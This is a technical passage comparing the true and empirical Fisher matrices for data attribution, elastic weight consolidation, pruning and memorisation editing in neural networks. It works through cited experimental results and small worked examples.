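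The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the effect of training on less data. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, often each half its size, and retrain the model on each one. For each query, such as the loss on one image, they record every retrained model's value. The method predicts this value by adding up the scores it gave to the examples in the model's training subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, usually averaged over many queries. It is 100 per cent if the method puts the retrained models in the right order and about zero if its ordering is random.

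Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also give different values, so researchers train several models per subset and average their values. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this randomness on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small images of cars and horses. Even when they retrained a model on each subset and used its result as the prediction, the LDS was only 50.3 per cent, which is a useful reference point for methods that don't retrain.

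A simpler test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and measure how much the query value changes. This doesn't evaluate the rest of the ranking, but it is closer to what an analyst wants when searching for the data behind one output.

The four-example regression from the previous section shows how the two tests differ. Removing one example changed the model's prediction by ±1 or ±0.1, depending on the example's residual. If we leave out each example in turn, the Fisher estimates rank the four retrained models correctly, for an LDS of 100 per cent. The empirical Fisher estimates give the small-residual examples ten times the influence of the others, but they still score 60 per cent because every sign is right. In the harsher removal test, we remove the example whose removal is estimated to lower the prediction most. The prediction falls by 1 if we choose that example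 with the Fisher matrix, but only by 0.1 if we use the empirical Fisher.

### Changing only the targets

Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Training adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to an image and teaches the network to predict that noise, with squared error as the loss. The label is therefore the added noise, and a sampled label is the network's own prediction plus fresh random noise with a variance of 1.

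Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimated the curvature with both kinds of target and used the results to attribute the loss on generated images. They did this with K-FAC and with EK-FAC, its eigenvalue-corrected version. They also compared two ways of treating weights that the network reuses at many positions in an image. The "expand" version squares the gradient from each position separately, while the "reduce" version adds the positions together before squaring. These are the scores on CIFAR-2, in per cent, with the best damping they found and with a very small default value:

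| Curvature estimate | Sampled, best damping | Real, best damping | Sampled, default | Real, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, expand | 26.7 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| K-FAC, expand | 20.6 | 17.6 | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| EK-FAC, reduce | 18.8 | not tested | 18.6 | not tested |
| K-FAC, reduce | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

Only the "expand" rows isolate the choice of target, because the two calculations there are identical except for where the targets come from. In the "reduce" version, the calculation with real targets also averages the gradients over different draws of noise before squaring them.

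Sampled targets did better in every pair, but the margins are small. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the errors were independent, the 1.5-point gap for EK-FAC would be about 1.2 standard errors of the difference, and the 3-point gap for K-FAC about 2.4. Both scores in each pair come from the same retrained models, so a paired comparison might be more precise. The other two choices made a larger difference. In the "expand" version, correcting the eigenvalues added 6.1 points with sampled targets and 7.6 with real ones. With sampled targets, using "expand" instead of "reduce" added 7.9 to 13.1 points.

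A small gap makes sense for this kind of model. Real labels distort the curvature when some examples have much larger residuals than others. Here the network predicts 3,072 numbers for each noisy image, and the experiment averaged over 250 noise draws, which evens out the differences between images. The LDS also depends only on rank order, so a curvature matrix that is uniformly too large or too small doesn't lower the score. In a language model, one token's residual can be thousands of times another's, so the choice of labels could matter more there. This prediction comes from the mathematics, and the diffusion experiment can't confirm it.

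### Why TRAK scored so much lower

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared their method with TRAK and with D-TRAK, a variant for diffusion models. Both use the empirical Fisher. The table gives the LDS in per cent with the best damping, followed in brackets by the score with the default damping:

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | EK-FAC, sampled targets | One retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10.3 (1.3) | 20.9 (0.1) | 26.7 (26.2) | 50.3 |
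| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 (5.2) | 15.4 (0.9) | 22.6 (20.4) | 41.2 |
| ArtBench | 9.8 (7.5) | 13.8 (1.0) | 16.9 (16.0) | 21.3 |

Using labels accounts for only 1.5 points of the 16.4-point gap between 10.3 and 26.7 on CIFAR-2, since EK-FAC with real targets scored 25.2. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the methods.

One difference is rank. TRAK averages each image's gradient over all the noise draws and then takes a single outer product, so on CIFAR-2 its matrix has a rank of at most 5,000. It works in a compressed space of 32,768 dimensions, down from 38.3 million weights. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and their gradients gᵢ are linearly independent, the empirical Fisher has an odd property. With G as the matrix whose columns are the N gradients, and ⁺ for the inverse restricted to directions with nonzero curvature,

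gⱼᵀ (GGᵀ/N)⁺ gᵢ = N if i = j, and 0 otherwise

If the query is the loss on one training image, that image gets a score of N and every other image gets exactly zero. By these scores, no training image would affect the loss on any other, however similar the two are. Damping prevents this, so a method of this kind might fail when the damping is too small.

The gradients may also be far from independent in practice. In a study of how diffusion models forget earlier tasks, Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients of different examples point in almost the same direction when the images are very noisy. The empirical Fisher then has an effective rank of one. All the information that distinguishes one image from another lies in the gradients' small components along the remaining directions, and inverting the matrix without damping magnifies these components enormously.

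TRAK's scores partly fit this account. The default damping hurt them most on CIFAR-2, where the number of images limits the rank, and less on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench, which have 50,000 training images each. But D-TRAK's scores collapsed on all three datasets, so rank can't be the whole explanation.

The ablation also seems to show that averaging before squaring causes more of the sensitivity to damping than real labels do. With real targets, the default damping lowered the score by at most 0.4 points in the "expand" version. In the "reduce" version, which averages over noise draws before squaring, it lowered the score from 6.2 to 0.6.

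This matters in practice because finding the best damping means calculating the LDS, which requires retraining the model many times, and an analyst who could do that would have little need for an attribution method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that TRAK's best scores were lower with smaller compressed spaces, and much worse when the gradients were stored as 16-bit numbers, the default in TRAK's software.

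In the removal test, the ranking of the methods was similar but the evidence was weaker. Removing the top 10 per cent of CIFAR-2 images for each query and retraining raised the loss on the generated image by 0.0044 for EK-FAC, 0.0037 for D-TRAK and 0.0031 for TRAK, compared with 0.0022 for removing random images. The standard errors were 0.0005 or 0.0006, so EK-FAC clearly beat random removal, but its lead over D-TRAK could be due to chance.

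### Wrong targets that raised the score

D-TRAK is a problem for any argument that relies on theory. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it by replacing the training loss in TRAK with functions that the model was never trained on. One is the squared size of the network's output, which is the usual loss with the target set to zero instead of to the real noise or a sample from the model.

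They still judged every version by how well it predicted changes in the real training loss. On CIFAR-2, using 1,000 noise levels, the scores in per cent were:

| Function used for the gradients | Generated images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| Bound on the image's log-probability (ELBO) | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| Squared size of the output | 23.9 | 32.4 |
| Plain average of the output's values | 21.5 | 30.4 |

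Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation. They conclude that methods derived from simplified assumptions won't necessarily work best on real networks, whose loss has many minima.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The true curvature of a squared-error loss doesn't depend on the target, so setting the target to zero leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix unchanged. Doing so changes the curvature in TRAK only because TRAK uses squared gradients of the loss. They also point out that Zheng and colleagues chose their functions for their high LDS and gained a lot by tuning the damping. As the earlier table shows, EK-FAC beat D-TRAK on all three datasets while using the real loss for both the query and training gradients.

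Noise in the gradients may also play a part. For a prediction ε̂ and real noise ε, the loss gradient is proportional to

Jᵀ(ε̂ − ε)

where J is again the Jacobian. With a target of zero it is proportional to Jᵀε̂ instead. Where the network predicts well, the residual ε̂ − ε is small and largely random, so its gradient takes many draws to estimate. The output itself is larger and steadier. Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this idea. With only 10 noise levels, the zero target scored 16.2 on generated images and the real loss 5.1, a ratio of about three. With 1,000 levels the ratio fell to about one and a half. A difference of 8.5 points remained, so gradient noise can explain only part of D-TRAK's advantage unless even 1,000 levels are too few.

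Mlodozeniec and colleagues' own method also performed better with an incorrect query. For predicting changes in the ELBO on CIFAR-2, using the ELBO as the query gave an LDS of 13.6 per cent, while using the training loss gave 27.1 per cent. The curvature and training gradients were the same in both cases. The 13.5-point gain was nine times as large as the change from switching between real and sampled targets in EK-FAC.

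The two queries contain the same squared errors but weight the noise levels differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that gradients at high noise levels often predicted changes in the loss at low noise levels better than the low-noise gradients did. They suspected that removing half the data was too large a change for a linear estimate, so they repeated the test, halving the weight on those images instead of removing them. This should have improved the estimates, but for images with little noise, the correct query completely failed to predict the change in loss.

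The influence estimates also predicted that removing a random half of the data would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as raise it, but after retraining, the loss nearly always rose. This error may not lower the LDS, because shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't change their order.

These results make it risky to judge a choice of target by the LDS alone. A wrong target can raise the score by cancelling another error in the method, and the same target may do harm once somebody fixes that error.

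### Does better curvature improve attribution?

The argument for sampled labels assumes that a matrix closer to the true curvature gives better attributions. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained classifiers on Digits, a dataset of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. To calculate the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 models on each, or about 5,000 models per setting.

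They compared the Hessian with four increasingly rough approximations: the Gauss-Newton matrix, a layer-by-layer version of it that leaves out the curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Better approximations generally had a higher LDS, and the differences narrowed as training went on. One exception came after 10 passes through the data, when going from the layer-by-layer version to EK-FAC slightly raised the LDS, even though this step contributed 30 per cent of the total approximation error.

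Hong and colleagues tested the choice of labels only indirectly, because none of these matrices is the empirical Fisher. They measured the effect of dropping the part of the Hessian that depends on labels, which is the step from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix. After 10 passes, this step caused 3.5 per cent of the approximation error but 72 per cent of the total loss in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes, when the residuals were smaller, it caused 5 per cent of the loss in LDS.

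Early in training, the real labels carry information about curvature that improves attribution. The empirical Fisher can't recover this information because it contains only products of first derivatives. Getting it would require the Hessian itself, which is impractical for a language model.

In the diffusion ablation, correcting the eigenvalues and sampling the targets both raised the LDS, which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues didn't measure how close each matrix was to the true curvature, and Hong and colleagues measured this only for small fully connected networks. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and ignored all directions with an eigenvalue below 0.0001 in magnitude, so their results might change under the damping that larger models require.

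### Language models with a known source

Retraining thousands of language models would take too much compute, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a different test. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed the sentences that contained it from the training text. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second got wrong. A good attribution method should trace these queries back to the removed sentences. The measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contain the pattern or fact.

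The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The study compared three methods, whose curvature estimates use different targets:

| Method | Targets in the curvature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | None, because it uses no curvature | Weakest overall |
| TrackStar | Real labels | Best on facts |
| K-FAC | Sampled labels | Best on all four grammatical patterns, close to TrackStar on facts |

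The best precision for the largest models was 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars" and 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best result was 35 per cent for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

The methods differ in too many other ways for the table to show that sampled labels suit grammar and real labels suit facts. For example, TrackStar builds its matrix from compressed gradients, including those of the queries, while K-FAC builds its matrices from the full layers and uses only the training text.

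Sindlinger and colleagues also applied K-FAC and EK-FAC in three ways that compress the gradients at different stages. Two gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.90. The third, which compresses the query gradients, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. They used only 16 pairs of queries for each pattern, but changing the compression can evidently reorder the results even when the labels stay the same.

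Other settings mattered less than they did for diffusion models. EK-FAC's average precision on the grammatical patterns was 56.1 per cent, compared with 55.9 for plain K-FAC. Reducing the damping tenfold lowered the average by 0.7 to 1.4 points. All the methods scaled each gradient to the same length, which may help explain why the results changed so little.

Precision is also a less direct measure than the LDS, because it assumes that the removed sentences are the influential ones. For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top results for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The test counts these as errors, but a model may learn partly from them. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, found the reflexive sentences with 100 per cent precision, so a method can do well on this test by matching words, without measuring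 influence.

Evidence from retraining is more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one study of fine-tuned models in which EK-FAC or K-FAC matched the effect of removing examples better than TrackStar did, and another in which using no curvature often did as well as EK-FAC.

A cleaner test would run K-FAC twice on the same language model, once with sampled labels and once with the real next tokens, and keep the compression, damping and scaling fixed. Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison of three methods is not a substitute for this test. Retraining on a few random subsets would show whether any change in the rankings was an improvement.

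### Finding mislabelled and memorised examples

The choice of labels can matter more when the aim is to find errors in the training data. In the previous section's regression example, it worked better to use real labels in the score and the model's outputs in the curvature. In a classifier, the effect of the labels used in the curvature depends on whether the examples share weights.

Suppose the training data contain 100 copies of the capital-city sentence, and one copy wrongly ends with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.98 and the other two cities 0.01 each. We can compare the copies by the squared length of their gradients at the logits, or by their self-influence:

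| Copy | Squared gradient length | Self-influence with Fisher | Self-influence with empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Canberra" | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Ends with "Sydney" | 1.94 | 99 | 100 |

All three measures single out the wrong copy, but they measure different things. With the Fisher matrix, the self-influence is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. With the empirical Fisher, it is one divided by the share of copies with the same label, so it depends on how rare the label is, not on how strongly the model disagrees with it.

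That difference matters if each sentence states a separate fact and the model stores each fact in its own weights. With 100 such facts and the same probabilities as before, the Fisher matrix gives a self-influence of 9,900 for a wrong label and about 2 for a correct one. The empirical Fisher gives 100 for every fact, so the scores no longer distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. A large network can have more weights than training examples, so this case is worth worrying about. Damping restores some of the difference, because an example with a tiny gradient then gets a lower score.

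Label noise also changes the rank and the main direction of the empirical Fisher. If all 100 copies end with "Canberra", their gradients are identical and the matrix has rank one. A single wrong label adds a second direction and contributes 97 per cent of the sum of the diagonal entries. Inverting the matrix shrinks that direction the most. The undamped empirical Fisher therefore gives the wrong copy an influence of exactly zero on the log-probability of Canberra. The Fisher matrix gives −1, correctly indicating that the wrong copy lowers that probability. An analyst using the empirical Fisher to find harmful data could therefore miss the wrong copy, even though its self-influence is high.

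None of these measures can be used to tell whether the model or the label is wrong. In the original example, the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.2. With the Fisher matrix, the correct sentence has a self-influence of 4 and the wrong one 0.43, so the correct sentence looks more suspicious. A high score is a reason to check an example, but someone still has to determine the right label.

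Memorised examples need a different approach, because once a model has fitted a wrong label, its prediction is close to that label. Suppose one example in a regression has a label 10 away from what the rest of the data predict, and a leverage of 0.99, meaning that the model's prediction follows the label almost completely. The residual is then 0.1, and the self-influence with the real label is 0.1² × 0.99, or about 0.0099. An ordinary example with a label 1 away from what the rest predict and a leverage of 0.01 has a residual of 0.99 and a self-influence of about 0.0098, so the real-label score can't separate the two.

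Averaging over the model's own outputs leaves only the leverages, 0.99 and 0.01, which easily separate the two cases. Real labels are therefore better for finding errors that the model has not fitted, while the model's predictions are better for finding examples it has memorised. Memorised examples are harder to find in a classifier, because their curvature shrinks as the model grows more confident. If an example's curvature falls well below the damping, its score will be low even when computed with the model's predictions.

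## Which better identifies the weights a model relies on?

The usual importance score for a weight is its entry on the diagonal of a curvature matrix. With the Fisher matrix, moving only weight i by a small amount d changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of about ½Fᵢᵢd². A weight with a large entry therefore can't move far without changing the predictions. With the empirical Fisher, the entry reflects only how much the move changes the log-probabilities of the labels.

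Researchers test such scores by holding the high-scoring weights in place while the model learns something new, or by deleting the low-scoring ones, and then measuring how much performance falls. Both tests take far less computation than the retraining tests for data attribution, and researchers have used each to compare real and sampled labels directly.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns one task and then trains on another usually gets much worse at the first. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, reduces this forgetting by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

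L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

Here θ̂ᵢ is the weight's value after the old task, Fᵢᵢ is its Fisher value on the old task's data, and λ sets how much the old task counts. For the same movement, a weight with a Fisher value of 0.2 is penalized 20 times as much as one with 0.01. Apart from λ, the penalty is the estimate ½dᵀFd of how far the predictions have moved, without the off-diagonal entries of F. EWC therefore keeps the model close to its old predictions, whether or not they were correct.

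Using real labels would protect the wrong weights if the model fits some of the old data much better than the rest. The empirical Fisher would give a very low score to a weight that matters only for the well-fitted data, so that weight could change almost freely even though the model's most reliable answers depend on it.

### Five ways to compute the diagonal

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025), a blog post, compares five methods that published work and code use to compute Fisher values. According to the post, the original EWC paper didn't explain how to compute these values, and later papers rarely do. Two of the methods sum over every possible class, one using all the old training data and the other using 500 examples. The third draws one label per example from the model, and the fourth uses the real label. The fifth also uses real labels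 but squares the combined gradient of 128 examples at a time.

The tests split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. The network learned the tasks in sequence, with a separate output layer for each. The table shows the final test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over 30 random seeds, at the best value of λ for each method:

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
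|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Real labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Real labels, squared batches | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 s |

On Split MNIST the methods tied. On Split CIFAR-10, both exact versions beat the other three. Van de Ven calls the improvement substantial, but the standard errors support a more cautious reading. If the errors are independent, the exact method's lead is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference over real labels and about 1.2 over sampled labels. Exact computation probably helped by a point or two. The gap of 0.49 points between sampled and real labels is less than half a standard error, so it could easily be chance,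 as van de Ven also says. All five methods beat no penalty by at least 13 points.

Two-class tasks are also a weak test of the choice of labels. Only the difference between the two logits affects the predictions, so the scores for the two classes point in opposite directions, and in the same direction once squared. Switching from real labels to the model's predictions therefore changes how much each example contributes, but not how its contribution is divided among the weights. With three or more classes, it can change both.

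Exact computation is also fast with two classes. The exact method with 500 examples added 41 seconds to training, while sampling a label for every example added 190 seconds. van de Ven recommends using fewer examples before giving up the exact sum over classes. That advice doesn't apply to a language model, where the exact sum would require tens of thousands of gradients per token.

### Squaring a whole batch

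Popular continual-learning libraries, including Avalanche and PyCIL, use the fifth method, which makes it probably the most common in the field. As with the optimizers discussed earlier, squaring a batch's average gradient doesn't give the empirical Fisher. For a weight whose gradient has mean ḡ and variance σ² across examples, it replaces the empirical Fisher value of ḡ² + σ² with, on average,

ḡ² + σ²/B

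At the end of training, the mean gradient ḡ is close to zero, so squaring gradients averaged over batches of B = 128 gives roughly the empirical Fisher value divided by 128. A larger λ can compensate. On Split MNIST, the best λ was orders of magnitude larger for squared batch gradients than for the exact method, and the factor of 128 alone would account for about two orders of magnitude. Copying λ from a paper that computed the diagonal differently can therefore make EWC look much worse than it is.

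If ḡ isn't zero, the ranking can change too. For example, one weight might have a mean gradient of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and another a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.44. Their empirical Fisher values are 1.01 and 1.44, so the second weight ranks higher. Averaging gradients over batches of 128 before squaring gives 0.018 and 0.011, so the first ranks higher. The batch version favours weights whose gradients tend to have the same sign across examples, which are the weights that training hasn't finished adjusting.

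### How many examples the two matrices need to agree

Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, tested EWC on a harder problem, recognising emotions from electrical recordings of the brain (EEG). They used a small convolutional network and two public datasets, DREAMER (23 people) and SEED (15 people), treating each new person as a new task.

They found that the empirical Fisher became close to the true Fisher in both direction and size after about 500 examples. They attribute this to the law of large numbers, but adding examples brings the two matrices together only if the model's probabilities match the data. The result therefore suggests that the labels here behaved roughly like samples from the model. We can't assume that figure holds for networks that have nearly memorised their training data.

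Peire and colleagues also warn that the Fisher matrix can approximate the Hessian poorly when the model is misspecified or hasn't converged, both of which are likely with noisy recordings. They base this on Kunstner and colleagues' theory, in which the gap between the two matrices can grow with the model's errors. But EWC couldn't simply use the Hessian instead, because away from a minimum the Hessian's diagonal can contain negative entries, and the penalty would then fall as the corresponding weights moved away from their old values.

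With real labels, muscle movements and other artefacts in the recordings can also raise the score of a weight that merely responds to noise, because the empirical Fisher value includes the variance of the gradient.

Better importance scores might not have made EWC work well on this problem. EWC raised average accuracy from 38.8 to 44.0 per cent on DREAMER but only from 57.6 to 58.1 on SEED, with no significant improvement in transfer to new people. Peire and colleagues found that different people often required conflicting changes to the same weights. When that happens, penalizing changes to the important weights also stops the model from learning, even if those weights are identified correctly.

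### Importance from the size of the output

Memory Aware Synapses avoids both labels and sampling. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, score a weight by how strongly the network's output F(x) responds to it. Doing this for every output separately takes one gradient per output, so they use the squared length of the output as a single target:

Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ | ∂‖F(xₙ)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

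Ωᵢ then replaces Fᵢᵢ in a penalty like that of EWC. The gradient doesn't vanish when the model fits its training data, because the output stays large even when the loss is close to zero. The method also works on unlabelled data, so it can measure which weights matter for the inputs a deployed system receives. The exact and sampled versions of EWC can do this too, because they don't need labels. Aljundi and colleagues list EWC as unable to do it, which is true only of the version that uses real labels.

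The length of the output is a crude measure of what the model predicts. In the capital-city example, the logits were 1.95 for Sydney, 0.69 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne, so the gradient of their squared length is (3.90, 1.38, 0). A weight that raises only Melbourne's logit scores zero, although it changes the probabilities and has a Fisher value of 0.09. A weight that raises all three logits equally scores 5.28, although it changes no probabilities and has a Fisher value of zero.

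Peire and colleagues, who applied the method to logits, argue that it handles noisy gradients better because it averages their sizes instead of their squares. On their data it did about as well as EWC, with an average accuracy of 42.1 per cent on DREAMER and 59.4 per cent on SEED. Its target, the squared size of the output, has little theoretical support, but it also gave D-TRAK its unexpectedly high scores in data attribution.

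### Deleting weights

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting weights to zero. Removing a weight of size w moves it by exactly w, so near a minimum the loss rises by about

½ w² Hᵢᵢ

where H is the Hessian. This is the score behind Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989. It shows why a Fisher value alone isn't enough for pruning. Deleting a weight of 0.001 with a Fisher value of 100 costs about 0.00005, while deleting a weight of 2 with a Fisher value of 0.1 costs 0.2.

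Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, measured the difference this makes. They computed the Fisher values from the model's own predictions, rejecting the empirical Fisher because it doesn't measure distance between models. Then they removed weights in steps, from none to all of them, without retraining. The scores below are the area under the accuracy curve, where 1 would mean no loss until the last weight is gone:

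| Network and dataset | Weight size | Fisher value | Both, recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.893 |
| Vision transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.865 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.791 |

In three of the four cases, the Fisher value alone did worse than removing the smallest weights. The combined score is |w|√Fᵢᵢ, which ranks weights in the same order as the Optimal Brain Damage formula with F in place of H. Berman and colleagues also tried following each weight's Fisher value all the way to zero. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this took 4.6 days instead of 37 seconds and gave the same score of 0.791.

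A diagonal score also ignores the ability of other weights to compensate. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the whole inverse matrix. It scores a weight by w²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) and, on deleting it, adjusts the remaining weights by

−w H⁻¹eᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 for the deleted weight and zeros elsewhere. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, made this practical for large image networks by using the empirical Fisher for H and building up its inverse one gradient at a time. On the network ResNet-20, their method clearly beat removing the smallest weights of each layer, while a diagonal Fisher score did worse than that simple rule once more than 30 per cent of the weights were gone.

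### Why real labels can work for pruning

Singh and Alistarh also made the comparison that data attribution mostly lacks. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, twice with the same settings, using real labels once and one sampled label per image the other time. The test accuracies in per cent, over three seeds, were:

| Weights removed | Real labels | Sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.10 ± 0.04 | 76.16 ± 0.02 |
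| 40% | 75.22 ± 0.07 | 75.31 ± 0.05 |
| 60% | 69.21 ± 0.05 | 69.29 ± 0.20 |
| 70% | 48.35 ± 0.22 | 48.74 ± 1.03 |
| 80% | 5.48 ± 0.45 | 5.77 ± 0.34 |

Sampled labels did better than real ones in every row, but always by less than half a point. Singh and Alistarh conclude that sampled labels are a safe choice when real ones aren't available. The small gap also means that using real labels did little harm here.

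One reason is that pruning doesn't depend on the matrix's scale. In small networks, Singh and Alistarh found that the empirical Fisher and the Hessian had a similar structure but different scales. If H is ten times too small, every pruning score is ten times too small and the ranking stays the same. The factor also cancels in the formula for adjusting the other weights, though only approximately with damping.

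The network also hadn't fitted its data perfectly. ResNet-50 gets almost a quarter of its test images wrong, so it is far from the conditions in which using real labels is most harmful. Singh and Alistarh reply to Kunstner and colleagues that the argument about vanishing gradients assumes every example's gradient goes to zero, which didn't happen in their own networks. They also found that a few hundred gradients were enough, and *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022), which builds on their approximation to choose groups of weights to remove together, confirms this.

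Uneven residuals could still mislead a pruning method that uses the empirical Fisher. In the four-example regression used earlier for influence functions, the Fisher matrix was diag(2, 2) and the empirical Fisher was diag(2, 0.02). Suppose the two weights are 0.5 and 3. Deleting the first would raise the loss by 0.25, and deleting the second would raise it by 9. The Fisher matrix predicts both increases exactly. The empirical Fisher predicts 0.25 and 0.09, so a method that relied on it would delete the second weight instead of the first.

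Scale doesn't matter for simpler pruning scores either. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher diagonal with the running average of squared gradients that optimizers such as Adam already keep, so nothing extra has to be computed. When 75 per cent of an image network's weights were removed, pruning with this average did slightly worse than pruning with the Fisher diagonal and much better than random removal, which is an easy baseline to beat.

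In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) also used real labels to prune large language models. Their mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many small subnetworks. They scored each hidden unit in these subnetworks by its squared label gradients on 128 solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Removing the 12 highest-scoring units out of 1.35 million cut one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9 to 0.8 per cent, while its average on knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the units lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 38.8 to 37.3.

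The score evidently finds units that the model needs, but these 12 would be hard to miss because their scores were about 1,000 times the average and their activations were far larger than normal. They also don't seem specific to mathematics, since accuracy on programming tasks fell from 28.6 to 10.7 per cent. He and colleagues trace the damage to attention patterns that keep long answers stable. Real labels suit the goal of keeping a model good at producing known answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether they rank the less extreme units better than sampled labels would.

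Some pruning methods don't need an output target because they are designed to preserve each layer's activity instead of the final prediction. Their loss is the squared difference between the original and pruned layer's activity, and its Hessian depends only on the layer's inputs. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) adapts this idea to networks with feedback connections. The disadvantage of these methods is that they also preserve activity that later layers don't use.

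### Weights that hold memorised text

The same kind of curvature can separate a language model's memorised passages from its more general abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC on OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They sampled the target tokens from the model's own predictions because the Fisher matrix requires it and because the method then needs no labels.

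Merullo and colleagues edited two weight matrices in each of three late layers. They rewrote the weights in terms of K-FAC's directions, each of which pairs an eigenvector from one of K-FAC's two matrices with an eigenvector from the other. They kept the directions with the most curvature, enough to account for 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, which were not used to tune the method, the share fell to 16.1 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a rival method that trains on examples of what to forget. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

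Memorised text depends on directions of low curvature, even though earlier work found sharp curvature around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues explain that each example is sharp in a different direction, so the average over millions of tokens is nearly flat in all of them, while directions that many inputs share remain curved. The model's confidence may also keep the curvature low, since a token it predicts with a probability of 0.999 adds little in any direction. With real labels, memorised tokens would add even less, because their squared gradients shrink faster as confidence rises. A curvature matrix computed with real labels might therefore separate memorised text more sharply, but it would also give low scores to directions the model uses for anything else it predicts well.

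Singular value decomposition breaks up a weight matrix without using gradients or targets, so comparing this edit with one based on that method shows how much the curvature contributed. The SVD edit did almost as well on the language model, leaving 3.0 per cent of the training passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature helped more in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits cut recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, but the curvature edit recovered the true label for 66.5 per cent of those images, compared with 58.9 per cent for the SVD edit.

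The edit also impaired some abilities other than recitation. The language model's performance was 95 to 106 per cent of its original level on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a source text, 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without a source, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one problem it wrote out the same correct reasoning as before the edit, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It still recalled most common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78 per cent.

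These losses come from averaging over text in which such facts and sums are rare. A weight can be essential to an uncommon ability and still have a low score, and sampling the targets from the model doesn't change that. Finding the weights behind arithmetic requires computing the curvature on arithmetic examples.

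## Which better reveals the mechanisms inside a model?

Matena and Raffel's method, NPEFF (non-negative per-example Fisher factorization), keeps a separate Fisher matrix for every example and looks for parts that recur, so that rare abilities aren't lost in an average.

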